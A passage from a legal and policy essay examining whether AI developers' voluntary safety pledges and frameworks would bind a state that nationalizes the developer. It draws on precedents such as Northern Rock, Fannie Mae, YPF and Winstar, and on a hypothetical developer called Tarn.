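Chile soon applied the test to a large debt. In 1967 it had bought 51% of the El Teniente mine for $80 million, and Kennecott's subsidiary had lent the money back to pay for the mine's expansion. After the nationalization, Kennecott went to court in New York to recover the loan. In 1972 the Chilean government agreed to pay most of it, but excluded a part it judged had not been usefully invested.

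Chile's government had earlier attracted investors with contracts that guaranteed them special legal or tax treatment. The 1971 amendment also allowed the state to change or end these guarantees by law when the national interest required it. A signed government guarantee therefore gave companies less security than they had expected, which is a bad sign for promises that a state inherits from someone else.

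### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are shareholder-owned American companies that buy home loans from lenders. In July 2008, Congress passed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act. It created a regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and allowed it to appoint itself conservator of either company. A conservator runs a troubled company in place of its directors and shareholders to preserve it. The agency took control of both companies that September, and the Treasury received the right to buy 79.9% of each company's common stock.

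Both companies remained separate legal persons with their debts and contracts intact, as they would after a share purchase. But the Act let the conservator repudiate a contract if it determined, "in its sole discretion", that performance would be "burdensome" and that repudiation would help the orderly administration of the company. The conservator had to do so within a reasonable time, which the agency later defined as eighteen months. The other party could claim compensation for its direct loss but not for lost profits or opportunities.

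The British, Chilean and American laws set different tests and gave the decision to different people, but each test was based on an obligation's value to the enterprise. If the other party objected, Britain's Coal Board had to persuade an arbitrator that a contract was unnecessary or imprudent. In Chile the president decided whether a loan had been useful, and in the United States the conservator decided whether a contract was a burden. Undertaking IV would do badly on any such test, because a promise to stop developing a model hardly affects the business while models are safe and becomes a burden once a model is dangerous enough to trigger it.

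The same American statute also imposed an obligation that resembles a safety pledge more than a trade contract does. Each company had to set aside 42 cents for every $1,000 of new business, with the money going to two affordable housing funds. The regulator had to suspend the contributions if it found that they would make a company financially unstable or prevent it from restoring its capital. It suspended them in November 2008, before either company had paid anything.

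The suspension lasted six years, although both companies had returned to profit in 2012. Housing campaigners and low-income tenants sued to end it, but a federal court in Florida dismissed the case in 2014 because they lacked standing, the direct personal stake needed to bring a claim. The agency's director, Melvin Watt, voluntarily ended the suspension in December 2014, and contributions began with the companies' 2015 business.

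This record may give some grounds for hope, since a government agency in full control of two companies restored a costly public-interest obligation without a court order. But the contributions were required by statute from the beginning. Congress had fixed the rate, named the beneficiaries and listed the grounds for suspension, so once the companies were profitable the agency had to explain why it was still withholding the money. No such law would require a government to restore a safety framework it had suspended for an emergency, and nobody would have to justify leaving it suspended.

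### Where a voluntary promise would fit

A legislature that drafts a transfer law works through the kinds of obligation a business normally has, a list that has changed little since the 1940s.

| Kind of obligation | What these laws do with it | Would the pledge count? |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | Leave them with the company or move them to the new body, sometimes without their security or only if the money was well spent | No, because the company owes nobody a sum of money under it |
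| Commercial contracts | Move them if they are of a listed kind, often with a power to disclaim, cancel or repudiate | Not by itself, but a contract that cites the framework would |
| Employment | Move it expressly, since general words may not be enough | No, although the staff who apply the framework may move |
| Pensions | Usually provide for them separately | No |
| Pending claims | Let court cases continue against the new holder | Only if somebody has already sued over the pledge |
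| Licences and permits | Keep them in force after the transfer | No, because a licence is permission from someone else |
| Restrictions on property | Keep or remove them, asset by asset | Only if an outsider has a legal right over the model itself |

The pledge alone fits none of these categories, because each involves another party who can demand something. In a statute, "obligations" normally means legal obligations, so the word in the Transport Act's long title probably doesn't cover the pledge either. The railway duties that Parliament had in mind came from earlier Acts.

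The continuity clauses offer a better argument. If a law treats the new body as the same legal person as the old company, the company's acts, including its agreement to the Seoul commitments, may count as the new body's own. A court could accept this and still find that no enforceable obligation had transferred, because the commitment was voluntary and the new body would be as free to revise it as the company was.

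Continuity between the company and its public successor could matter more under the California and New York laws that hold large developers to their published frameworks. If a transfer law treated the company's framework as published by its successor, the duty to follow it might continue, provided that those state laws applied to a public body. A federal takeover could well displace the state laws.

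### One developer, two takeovers

Suppose a British developer called Tarn has agreed to the Seoul commitments and published version five of its safety framework. It has promised a bank by contract that it will follow version five, and it has agreed to let an outside laboratory test its models and publish the results. It employs forty people on safety evaluations and owes a cloud computing company £200 million. The government decides that it needs Tarn's models and asks Parliament to pass a law nationalizing the company.

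If the law transfers all of Tarn's shares to a minister, Tarn still employs the forty evaluators and owes the £200 million, and version five of its framework remains its published policy. The bank can still claim damages if Tarn breaks the safety term, and the outside laboratory can still insist on its access. Suppose the minister then appoints new directors who want to release a model that version five would hold back. They can replace it with a version six that has a higher threshold and publish their reasons, as the Seoul text requires. But the contract with the bank names version five, so the directors would still have to negotiate with the bank, pay it, or ask the minister to cancel the term if the law allows that.

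In the other version, the law moves Tarn's models, computers, staff and listed contracts to a new public corporation. Tarn survives as a company with a compensation claim and remains on the list of signatories, but its pledge has no practical effect because it has no models left to release. The corporation that now holds the models has never made a pledge. It would also own the copyright in the text of version five, since copyright is property and transfers with the rest, but owning the text would not oblige it to do what the text describes.

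What happens to the contracts would depend on the schedule. The debt to the cloud company would probably transfer, since the corporation needs the computers. The contract with the bank would probably transfer too if the corporation wanted the income, and the safety term would transfer with it unless the law let ministers strike it out. The testing agreement is the most at risk because it brings in no money. A board looking for contracts the business does not need would quickly identify it, particularly if Tarn had signed it after the government announced its plans.

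The forty evaluators would probably have the most influence on what happened next. They would bring their tests and working habits, and the corporation would need a procedure for deciding when to release a model. Its managers might adopt version five simply because it already existed, but they would be making a new policy and could choose a different one.

Parliament could settle the matter by adding a clause that requires the corporation to follow version five until the minister lays a replacement before both Houses. This would give the framework a firmer legal basis than it had under private ownership. The coal law did something comparable for mine safety by requiring the Coal Board to direct its policy to securing "the safety, health and welfare of persons in their employment", regardless of what the colliery companies had promised their miners.

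## Northern Rock: a charitable covenant ended by the takeover order

In 1997 Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in Newcastle, promised by deed to give a share of its profits to charity. The deed made this promise legally much stronger than anything the companies agreed to in Seoul. The British government nationalized the bank in February 2008 by taking its shares. This would normally have left the bank's promises in place, but the order that transferred the shares also ended the deed.

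### The 1997 covenant

Northern Rock, a building society (a lender owned by its savers and borrowers), became a listed company on 1 October 1997. The day before, it made a Deed of Covenant with a new charity, the Northern Rock Foundation. According to *Northern Rock Foundation History and Achievements* (Robinson, 2015), which the Foundation commissioned, the bank agreed to give the Foundation 5% of its pre-tax profits every year, mainly to help disadvantaged people in North East England and Cumbria. No other building society that became a bank did the same.

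The Foundation also held a special class of shares. The law protected the new bank from takeover for only five years, and its directors wanted the charity to survive a change of owner. If another company took over the bank, the Foundation would receive 15% of the bank's market value as a permanent endowment. *Northern Rock plc*, a company profile on Encyclopedia.com, describes this as a "poison pill", a device to deter hostile bidders. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the arrangement specified what would happen to the promise after a takeover.

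The founders had expected the covenant to produce about £9 million a year. It produced £9.9 million in 1998 and £31.3 million in 2006, and the Foundation thought a takeover might give it about £1 billion.

The bank had grown by borrowing heavily on the financial markets, which stopped lending to it in 2007. That September, customers queued to withdraw their savings. By the end of the year the bank owed the government a net £26.9 billion and had made a pre-tax loss of £167.6 million, according to Northern Rock's *Annual Report and Accounts 2008*. The financial regulator still considered it solvent, and its accounts showed £1.7 billion of shareholders' equity, but it had run out of funding and could not have continued without the state. By the end of 2008, further losses had made its equity negative.

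### What the Transfer Order did

The Chancellor, Alistair Darling, announced the nationalization on Sunday 17 February 2008. Parliament passed the necessary Act that Thursday, and the Treasury made the takeover order the same day, with effect from the start of Friday. According to the House of Lords journal, the Treasury laid the order before the House after peers had gone home. As a negative instrument, the order stood unless Parliament voted against it. Ministers had published a draft, but the charitable covenant had ended before peers next sat.

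HM Treasury's *The Northern Rock plc Transfer Order 2008* (2008) transferred all the bank's shares, including the Foundation's, "free from all trusts, liabilities and incumbrances" to a government lawyer holding them for the Treasury (Article 2). It then converted each foundation share into an ordinary share and terminated the deed (Article 6).

The foundation shares were meant to give the charity a valuable stake if the bank changed hands. The order converted them, treating the conversion as the bank's own act under its articles of association, but by then they belonged to the Treasury. The Foundation lost both its annual income and the endowment meant to protect it in a takeover.

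The order gave no reason for ending the deed. Darling had argued, in *Statement By The UK Chancellor Of The Exchequer, Rt Hon Alistair Darling* (2008), that public ownership would secure "the entire proceeds" of a later sale for the government. That would have been impossible if a charity still owned 15% of the bank. A buyer would probably also have paid less for a bank that owed 5% of its profits to charity indefinitely.

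Former shareholders could seek compensation, which an independent valuer would assess. But HM Treasury (2008) said the government should not have to pay for any value that depended on taxpayers' support. Shareholders received nothing at the time of the transfer, according to *Valuing the Rock* (Ashford, 2008), and the valuer eventually awarded them nothing.

Article 12 of the order that ended the charity's deed kept many of the bank's financial contracts in force, because the Treasury needed them to continue. Under this article, the takeover could not end those contracts, put the bank in default, or let a lender demand early repayment or more collateral.

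The article also covered the consequences of "any other thing done" by virtue of the order or in connection with it. Suppose a lender to an AI developer could demand repayment if the developer abandoned its safety framework. If a takeover order with this wording cancelled the framework, the lender would probably lose that right. The lender would have a better case if new directors dropped the framework a year later for reasons of their own.

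Under Article 11, while the Treasury owned the whole bank, nobody could sue its directors for anything they did or failed to do as directors unless the Treasury agreed in writing. This covered new directors and any existing ones whom the Treasury approved. It did not stop customers or creditors from suing the bank itself. Under a similar clause, anyone who wanted to sue the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic for neglecting the company's public purpose would need the government's permission.

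Article 17 of the order protected ministers, the Treasury, the Bank of England and their staff from being treated as shadow directors for a list of purposes. In British company law, a shadow director is someone whose instructions a company's directors usually follow, and who can therefore owe some of the same duties. The listed purposes included directors' general duties and liability for wrongful trading, which can arise when a company carries on after its insolvency has become unavoidable.

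Darling had promised the bank "complete commercial autonomy", but a senior Treasury official sat on its board and the Treasury approved its business plan. The first plan was to shrink the bank and repay the government's loan quickly, partly by helping borrowers move their mortgages to other lenders. In January 2009 the bank announced that it would slow this programme, and in February it announced up to £14 billion of new lending over two years. Northern Rock said it had done so to support government policy. More lending may well have been sensible in a recession, but the strategy of a supposedly independent company had changed within a year to suit the government's priorities. A state that took over an AI company could change a safety threshold in the same way.

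Article 18 concerned the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets people request information from public bodies, including companies that the government wholly owns. Under the first part, Northern Rock did not count as a publicly owned company. Under the second part, which the order's explanatory note does not mention, the bank did not count as holding information on the Treasury's behalf. Without the second part, people could have asked the Treasury for documents that the bank was keeping for it. They could still request papers that the Treasury held itself.

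The House of Lords opposed this exemption and voted by 164 to 133 to add a freedom of information clause to the bill, as UK Parliament's *Banking (Special Provisions) Bill* (2008) records. In the Commons debate that followed (Hansard, 2008), the Treasury minister Yvette Cooper argued that the bank would perform no public function, that the state would own it only temporarily, and that disclosure could help its competitors. A colleague pointed out that the Freedom of Information Act already protected commercially sensitive information. Cooper replied that this protection depended on a public interest test, so the bank could not be sure what it would have to release. The Conservative spokesman, Philip Hammond, accused ministers of legislating that a publicly owned company was not publicly owned.

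MPs rejected the Lords' clause by 268 votes to 171, and the Lords gave way that night, according to Professional Adviser's *Lords backs down on Northern Rock demands*. Cooper had said that a company the government meant to keep indefinitely would be "a completely different matter". By that reasoning, an AI laboratory under permanent public ownership should have to answer requests about its safety tests, although a government could still refuse many such requests on national security grounds.

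### What replaced the covenant

When Darling announced the takeover, he guaranteed the Foundation at least £15 million a year for three years. The bank would pay the money, and any buyer during that time would have to honour the guarantee. He also asked the new board to find the Foundation a viable long-term future.

| Period | Promise to the Foundation | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 to February 2008 | 5% of pre-tax profits, under the deed | £9.9 million in 1998, £31.3 million in 2006, nothing on the 2007 loss |
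| 2008 to 2010 | At least £15 million a year, guaranteed by the Chancellor | £15 million a year |
| 2010 to 2012 | 1% of the new bank's pre-tax profits | Nothing |
| 2012 to 2013 | The 1% covenant, extended by Virgin Money | Nothing |
| 2013 and 2014 | Donations from Virgin Money | £0.5 million, then £1 million |

In the short term, the Foundation did better under the guarantee than it would have done under the deed. The bank lost £1.4 billion in 2008 and £0.3 billion in 2009, according to the National Audit Office's *The creation and sale of Northern Rock plc* (2012), and its successor lost about £200 million in 2010. The deed's five per cent share of profits would therefore have paid nothing, whereas the guarantee was worth £45 million over the three years. The Foundation's annual income was still only about half what it had been, and it had to make nearly half its staff redundant.

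The guarantee was also temporary. In January 2010 the government split the bank in two. The original company kept most of the old mortgages and became Northern Rock (Asset Management), while a new company took over the savings accounts, some of the better mortgages and the Northern Rock name. With government approval, the new bank promised the Foundation 1% of its pre-tax profits until the end of 2012, but it made no profit. The old company said it could not support the Foundation.

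The government agreed to sell the new bank to Virgin Money in November 2011. Virgin Money promised to extend the existing arrangement with the Foundation to the end of 2013. In the Commons, an MP from the region asked for "a cast-iron guarantee" that the Foundation would exist after that. The minister, Mark Hoban, replied that this was for Virgin Money and the Foundation to discuss (Hansard, 2011). The government still owned the bank and could have tried to make long-term support a condition of the sale, perhaps by accepting a lower price.

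In 2014, after its two donations, Virgin Money offered £1 million a year for five years if the Foundation could raise £3 million a year from local businesses. The Foundation concluded that this would mean competing with other charities for the same donors. Its trustees then asked the Chancellor, by now George Osborne, for help, and suggested using profits from UK Asset Resolution, the state-owned group that included the original Northern Rock company. He refused, and that September the trustees began preparing to close the Foundation. Osborne did give £4 million from fines on banks to a new, much smaller charity set up by Virgin Money.

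The company that made the 1997 promise still existed, and by then its group was profitable again, so the bank's losses no longer explained why the Foundation had no income. If the deed had remained in force, the Foundation might have had a legal claim to some of that profit. Instead it had to ask for a contribution, which the government could refuse.

### How far the comparison with an AI pledge goes

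The deed was legally binding, so the Treasury could not ignore it and ended it through an article in the takeover order. The article identified the deed by its date and parties, so anyone reading the order could see what the Foundation had lost. A government taking over an AI developer would not need such an article to free the company from a voluntary pledge, because the pledge would not be legally binding.

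The Foundation also had the support of charities across the region that depended on its grants, and Robinson attributes the £15 million guarantee to public and private pressure. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, are meant to protect the public as a whole, and no organisation would lose its income if a government dropped them.

A promise to pay money is easier to replace than a promise about conduct. The Foundation went from making more than 300 grants a year to around 150, and the average grant shrank, but those grants still helped people. But a developer that withholds one dangerous model and releases another has not kept half of undertaking IV in any useful sense. The covenant also never stopped Northern Rock from making a loan, whereas a safety pledge could block the work a government wanted the company to do.

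Northern Rock was a failing bank, and in 2009 the National Audit Office concluded that public ownership had offered the best prospect of protecting taxpayers. That made it easier to defend cutting a charity's income. A government that nationalized a successful AI developer would be more likely to argue that the pledge was slowing down something the country urgently needed, because it could not cite financial distress in the same way.

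Another promise the bank made is closer to a safety framework. After the takeover, it adopted a "competitive framework" so that it would not use the government's backing to take business from other banks. Its limits included holding no more than 1.5% of Britain's retail deposits and making no more than 2.5% of new mortgage loans. When savers began moving money into the bank in September 2008, it acted to stay within the framework, and it reported that it had kept its balances within the limits that year.

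A state-owned company can therefore adopt voluntary limits and keep them even when customers want to bring it more business. But Northern Rock had strong reasons to do so. Its rivals could complain, Britain's competition authority had agreed to report every year on the effects of its government support, and its business plan had to satisfy the state aid rules of the European Commission, which did not answer to the bank's owner, the British government.

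## Whether courts will hold a government to an inherited promise

A contract that requires a developer to follow its safety framework could survive a takeover, and a state-owned company that broke it would have no special defence. But if a statute had moved the contract to a ministry, the other party would be suing the government. English and American judges have often released governments from promises that would bind a private firm. In the leading cases the government had made the promise itself, and a promise it only inherited is unlikely to get more protection.

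### Executive necessity

During the First World War, Britain held neutral ships in its ports and generally released one only when another arrived to replace it. The Swedish owners of the *Amphitrite* therefore asked the British Legation in Stockholm to guarantee the ship's release before they sent it. The Legation replied that the ship would qualify for release if at least 60% of its cargo was approved goods. The first voyage went as agreed, but after the second the authorities refused to let the ship leave, and its owners sued for damages.

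In *Rederiaktiebolaget Amphitrite v The King* (1921), Mr Justice Rowlatt dismissed the claim. He accepted that the government could bind itself by a commercial contract, but held that it could not "fetter its future executive action", which had to depend on the country's needs when the question arose. He read the Legation's letter as a statement of the government's intentions, much as the Court of Appeal later read the parent company's letter in the Malaysia Mining case.

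*Rederiaktiebolaget Amphitrite v The King* is a short judgment by a single trial judge. In *Robertson v Minister of Pensions* (1949), Mr Justice Denning tried to confine it to contracts whose express or implied terms allowed the government to withdraw. Courts still cite it, and vLex lists 60 cases that do so, including a South African one from 2015.

If a ministry held a developer's models, a promise not to release one during a war would closely resemble the promise to the *Amphitrite*'s owners. A promise to pay a bank £50 million if the model were released would look more commercial. Both promises concern the decision to release the model, but under the second the government could still release it if it paid the bank.

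### Sovereign acts and unmistakable terms

American law has a similar defence. According to Justice Sanford's opinion, a New Yorker named Horowitz bid on 20 December 1919 for Japanese silk that the army's Ordnance Department was selling. The government sold it to him but did not ship it promptly, because the United States Railroad Administration, which ran the railroads after President Wilson took them over, had placed an embargo on silk freight. By the time the silk moved, Horowitz had lost his chance to resell it at a profit.

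In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a buyer's claim against the government over goods held up by an embargo. The court held that the United States, when sued as a contractor, is not liable for an obstruction caused by its "public and general acts as a sovereign". It reasoned that a buyer should not do better by contracting with the government than with a private seller, whom the embargo would have held up too.

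The defence depends on the act being general. A law requiring every AI developer to give the military its best model would probably qualify. An order cancelling one developer's safety covenant, as the Northern Rock order cancelled a charity's deed, would be much harder to describe as general.

A second American rule, the unmistakability doctrine, protects a government's power to change the law. Courts will not read a contract as surrendering a sovereign power unless it does so in unmistakable terms. The most important test of both defences arose from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. To encourage healthy lenders to take over failing ones, regulators let the buyers count "supervisory goodwill", roughly the amount by which a failed lender's debts exceeded its assets, towards the capital they were legally required to hold. Congress abolished this treatment in 1989. Some buyers raised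 new capital and survived, but many failed, as the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar* recounts.

Three of the lenders sued for breach of contract, and seven of the nine justices sided with them in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996). Justice David Souter, writing for four justices, concluded that the unmistakability rule did not apply because the lenders wanted money rather than an exemption from the new law, and the government had agreed to bear the risk that the rules would change. Fed Circuit Blog's *United States v. Winstar Corp* quotes the result, that the government was "liable in damages for breach" even though Congress had barred it from performing. Justice Antonin Scalia and two other justices thought the rule did apply but the promise was clear enough to satisfy it.

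Souter also rejected the sovereign acts defence, in a passage only two colleagues joined. He reasoned that a law is not "public and general" in the *Horowitz* sense if a substantial part of its effect is to release the government from its own contracts.

*Winstar* helps claimants who have an actual contract. In a later case from the same crisis, the Federal Circuit, which hears most contract appeals against the United States, upheld damages because a new law had breached the contract's implied duty of good faith by withdrawing benefits the government had promised. But a claimant has to show that the government was a party, that an official with authority made the promise, that the promise covered a change in the law, and that its breach caused a measurable loss. A safety framework on a company's website fails the first requirement. So does a company's contract with its bank, unless a statute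 makes the government a party in the company's place.

### Promises short of a contract

Without a contract, a claimant might argue that it relied on what officials said. That argument rarely works against the United States. Charles Richmond, a retired navy welder on a disability pension, asked a navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing his pension. The office gave him an out-of-date answer, and he took extra work as a school bus driver. He earned too much under the current law and lost six months of benefits.

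In *Office of Personnel Management v Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay because the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only as Congress has authorised, and an official's mistake cannot authorise it. The Court did not rule out estoppel against the government entirely, but noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel it had reviewed. A researcher who joined a laboratory because of its safety framework could therefore lose the reliance argument described earlier once a federal agency became the employer.

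English courts are more willing to hold public bodies to their promises. Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled after a road accident, moved in 1993 with a few other patients to Mardon House, a health authority facility. The authority had promised them a home there for life, but in 1998 it decided to close the building. In a 1999 judgment, reported in 2001, the Court of Appeal held that she had a legitimate expectation of staying. The authority could break its promise only if the court itself found that an overriding public interest justified it, and saving money was not enough.

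To succeed on this basis, a claimant needs a clear, unambiguous and unqualified promise from a public body. It helps if the promise was made to only a few people, as in *Coughlan*, and if they relied on it. A claimant relying on a developer's pledge would struggle with each of these conditions. The company was private when it made the pledge, it made the pledge to nobody in particular, and the signatories reserved the right to change their approach. The claim would be stronger if a minister announced after the takeover that the old framework would stay in force, since that would be the government's own promise.

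A claimant would still have to overcome the government's security arguments. In *Bancoult (No 2)* (2008), the House of Lords ruled by three votes to two that ministers could again bar the Chagos Islanders from their homeland, which includes a major American base, after a Foreign Secretary had said they could return to some of the islands. The majority found no clear promise and gave weight to the government's concerns about defence and cost. A government that released an AI model early would probably give similar reasons. Even a successful claimant would normally get an order cancelling the decision, not damages.

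### YPF: a promise written for a future state owner

The closest test of a company promise written to bind a later state owner comes from Argentina. YPF, the country's largest oil company, belonged to the state until 1993, when the government sold most of it to investors. Buyers had reason to fear that a later government would take the company back, so Argentina and YPF amended its bylaws before the sale.

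The Second Circuit's *Petersen Energía Inversora et al. v. Argentine Republic* (2026) describes the arrangement. Anyone who acquired more than 15% of YPF's ordinary shares had to make a tender offer, a public offer to buy out all the other shareholders, at an above-market price fixed by formula. Section 28(A) applied this requirement to the Argentine government if it came to own or control 49% "by any means or instrument". Any shares it acquired without a tender offer would carry no votes or dividends. The prospectus advertised these protections, and sales of YPF securities on the New York Stock Exchange raised more than $1.1 billion.

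On 16 April 2012 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner announced that the state would take 51% of YPF from its Spanish majority owner, Repsol. An official administrator took control that day, and Congress passed the expropriation law on 3 May. The deputy economy minister told the Senate that the tender offer rule was a "bear trap" and that it would be stupid to respect it. At a shareholders' meeting in June, the government voted its shares despite objections from several investors that those shares had no votes under the bylaws.

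Repsol eventually accepted $5 billion. The other shareholders, including the Petersen group, got no offer. Petersen had borrowed heavily to buy about 25% of YPF and relied on YPF's dividends to pay the interest. When the dividends stopped, it became insolvent. Burford Capital, a company that finances lawsuits, bought the right to most of any winnings for €15 million. Petersen sued Argentina and YPF in New York in 2015, and Eton Park, an American hedge fund with about 3%, followed in 2016.

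#### Immunity

Foreign states are normally immune from suit in American courts, but the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act makes an exception for commercial activity. The exception covers acts that a private party could also perform, and it can apply to conduct abroad that has a direct effect in the United States. Argentina argued that one suit against it was really about an expropriation, which only a state can carry out.

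In *Petersen Energía Inversora, S.A.U., et al. v. Argentine Republic, et al*, Judge Chin (2018) treated Argentina's taking of Repsol's YPF shares as a sovereign act, but the duty it triggered to buy out the other shareholders as commercial. Private buyers of YPF shares had the same kind of duty. He compared it to a government's contract to buy bullets if it declares war. Only a state can declare war, but paying for the bullets is still commerce. Argentina's failure to make the buyout offer had a direct effect in the United States because Argentina should have made it there, for securities listed in New York. The Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal in 2019.

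A safety pledge could pass this test if it were a duty to pay. A bare promise not to deploy a model is harder to classify. Private companies make such promises too, but a government that deployed the model for military purposes would say it was exercising a sovereign power.

#### The judgment and its reversal

In 2023 Judge Loretta Preska awarded Petersen and Eton Park about $16.1 billion, nearly half of it interest. WilmerHale's *Second Circuit Vacates $16.1 Billion Judgment in Long‑Running Litigation Against Argentina* (2026) calls it the largest judgment ever against a sovereign in an American court. In June 2025 she ordered Argentina to hand over its YPF shares towards payment. Bloomberg Law's *Argentina Gets $16 Billion US Judgment Tossed on Appeal* (2026) reports that the award had grown to more than $18 billion by the time of the appeal ruling.

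On 27 March 2026 the appeals court reversed the judgment, two to one. Chin, who had written the immunity ruling, also wrote this one. He accepted that Argentina had broken the bylaws, and called the breach a "knowing and flagrant violation" of its promises to foreign investors. But YPF was an Argentine company whose bylaws specified Argentine law, and he found two independent reasons why Argentine law did not allow this claim.

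The first was that bylaws are rules for running a company and do not usually create promises that one shareholder can sue another for breaking. Section 28(A) named the government, but only to set a higher threshold for it than for other buyers. It did not name the minority shareholders as beneficiaries, and they owed the government nothing in return. The plaintiffs had not found an Argentine case that awarded one shareholder damages from another on this basis. Under Argentine company law, shareholders could challenge decisions that broke the bylaws, and some had gone to court in Argentina to demand a tender offer, though the opinion does not mention any who obtained one.

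The second reason was Argentina's general expropriation law, which bars third parties from bringing actions that "impede the expropriation or its effects". The plaintiffs pointed out that their claim had not stopped the state from taking the shares. Chin answered that ten years of litigation and an award worth about 45% of Argentina's 2024 budget had certainly interfered. He cited a 1975 case in which the country's Supreme Court refused to enforce a city's contractual promise to give an electricity company five years' notice before expropriating it. The claim for promissory estoppel failed as well.

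Judge José Cabranes dissented, arguing that the appeals court should have deferred to a trial judge who had spent more than a decade on the facts and the Argentine law. He also noted that Argentina itself had calculated the cost of the tender offer. Petersen Energia's *Application to the Hon. Sonia Sotomayor for an Extension of Time* (2026) puts that estimate at $11 billion to $14.5 billion.

The full appeals court refused to rehear the case on 2 June. The shareholders asked the Supreme Court on 30 September to hear it, according to Punto Biz's *Juicio YPF* (2026). Preska formally voided her judgment on 19 October, according to The Rio Times' *YPF Oil Group Case Closed, US$16.1B Voided* (2026), so for now Argentina owes these shareholders nothing. Fifteen US states and territories have backed the shareholders' petition, according to Perfil's *Juicio por YPF* (2026), and Argentina filed its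 opposition on 2 December. Perfil's *Argentina le pidió a la Corte de EE.UU. que no revise* (2026) adds that Burford has brought a $14.4 billion claim before the World Bank's arbitration centre for investment disputes, where cases usually take five to ten years.

### Could a developer write a pledge that a state owner would have to pay for?

A developer that feared a takeover could try to make its safety framework harder to drop by using its charter, a trust with a veto, or a contract with an outsider. Suppose that Tarn, the imaginary British developer from the earlier example, considers all three.

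#### The charter

Tarn could put version five of its framework in its articles of association and add that any government owner must follow it or buy out the other shareholders. This is close to what YPF did. Tarn could improve the wording by naming the people entitled to payment and stating what they give in return, which would answer part of the appeals court's first objection. The second objection would still stand if the nationalizing state's own law overrode such terms, and an owner with enough votes could delete the article.

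Chin noted two American decisions, applying Delaware and Kentucky law, that also refused to let one shareholder sue another for breach of bylaws. YPF's bylaws automatically stripped the government's shares of their votes, but this made no difference at a meeting that the government controlled.

#### A trust with a veto

Tarn could instead issue a special share to an independent trust and require the trust's consent to any weakening of the framework. This would work well against an ordinary buyer. It might also work against a government that took only part of the company, as Argentina did, because the trust would keep its share and could ask a court to stop the directors from acting without its consent.

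A government that took every share would also take the trust's, as happened to the Northern Rock Foundation's special shares. The trust could claim compensation, but a share with a veto and no dividends has little market value, so the state might owe almost nothing for taking the veto. Tarn could make the share expensive to take by requiring a large payment if the trust lost its veto. But the trust would then rely on a promise of money, which a contract can secure more directly.

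#### A contract with an outsider

The most promising device is a contract between Tarn and a named outsider, such as a bank, an insurer or a charity, who gives something of value in return. The contract should cite version five by date and set a sum payable if Tarn or any successor abandons it. Without an agreed sum, a charity would struggle to prove that the release of a dangerous model had caused it any loss. English courts enforce such a sum unless it is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in performance, as the UK Supreme Court held in *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015). American courts generally require the sum to be a reasonable forecast of the loss, which would be difficult to produce here.

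The contract should also say that an order from Tarn's owner is no excuse. In *Czarnikow v Rolimpex* (1979), the Polish state trading company Rolimpex had sold sugar to a London merchant when the government banned sugar exports after a poor harvest. Their contract excused the seller if government intervention prevented delivery. The House of Lords let Rolimpex rely on that clause, even though the state owned it, because Rolimpex was separate from the state and had not arranged the ban. A nationalized Tarn could make the same argument if a minister ordered it to release a model.

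Choosing a foreign law to govern the contract would help more than any other term in it. The YPF shareholders got into an American court but lost under Argentine law. In *Adams v National Bank of Greece* (1961), English law governed the bonds. A Greek bank had guaranteed them, then merged into a new bank under a Greek statute that made the new bank liable for the old bank's obligations. Greece later changed the statute to remove that liability retroactively. The House of Lords held the new bank to the guarantee because a Greek law could not cancel a debt governed by English law. Tarn could similarly borrow from a New York bank under New York law, with payment due in New York and a waiver of immunity. A British statute could still transfer Tarn's business, but a New York court would have good reason to treat the debt as still owed.

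The same contract is weaker in the courts of the state that carries out the takeover. *Omnia Commercial Co. v United States* (1923) arose after the American government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of steel plate for a year and told it not to perform its contract to sell plate to Omnia at well below the market price. The Supreme Court refused to compensate Omnia for the lost bargain, reasoning that the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated the contract. A charity whose safety contract became worthless because the government had requisitioned a developer's models might also be refused compensation. *Winstar* would help the charity only if the government had become a party to the contract.

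Winning in a foreign court may not lead to payment either. Argentina has still not paid a 2017 arbitration award over its expropriation of the airline Aerolíneas Argentinas, although American courts have enforced it with a $390 million judgment and this year let the creditor seek the seizure of Argentine assets, as Perfil reported. The date of a contract also matters, as it did under Britain's coal statute, because Argentina's expropriation law disregards contracts an owner makes about the property after the law declaring the expropriation takes effect.

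Even a contract that met all these conditions would give the outsider money and leave the state free to release the model. Only a very large sum might deter a government that badly wanted to release it, but the YPF ruling suggests that a large sum carries a risk. The court cited the size of the award as one reason for finding that the shareholders' claim impeded the expropriation.

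## Whether the company's signature becomes the state's in international law

A contract with a nationalized developer gives rights only to the other party. If the state releases a dangerous model, most of the people at risk will have no such contract, and many will live in other countries. Their governments could complain that the state had broken the pledge, but only if the takeover had made the company's promise an obligation the state owes to other states.

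### State succession concerns territory

The law of state succession does not pass a company's pledge to a state that takes the company over. State succession occurs when one state replaces another in responsibility for a territory's international relations, as when the Czech Republic and Slovakia replaced Czechoslovakia in 1993. A 1978 convention covers the old state's treaties. A later one, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1983 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property* (1983), covers its property, archives and debts. Neither applies to a nationalized firm's promises, because a company has no territory and makes no treaties. A vesting statute can transfer a firm's legal obligations, but only under the state's own law.

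Lawyers have not even settled whether a new state inherits responsibility for its predecessor's wrongs. The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, took up the question in 2017. In 2024 it decided to stop and to write a report explaining the difficulties, according to its guide to the project, *Succession of States in respect of State responsibility*. *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission* (Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, 2026) lists the topic among those still before the Commission this year.

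### When a developer's acts count as the state's

The rules of attribution determine whose conduct counts as a state's. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) is the standard statement of these rules. The General Assembly took note of the articles that December without making them a treaty, but international courts rely on them. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) had already described the rule on state organs as customary law, the unwritten law that applies to states generally.

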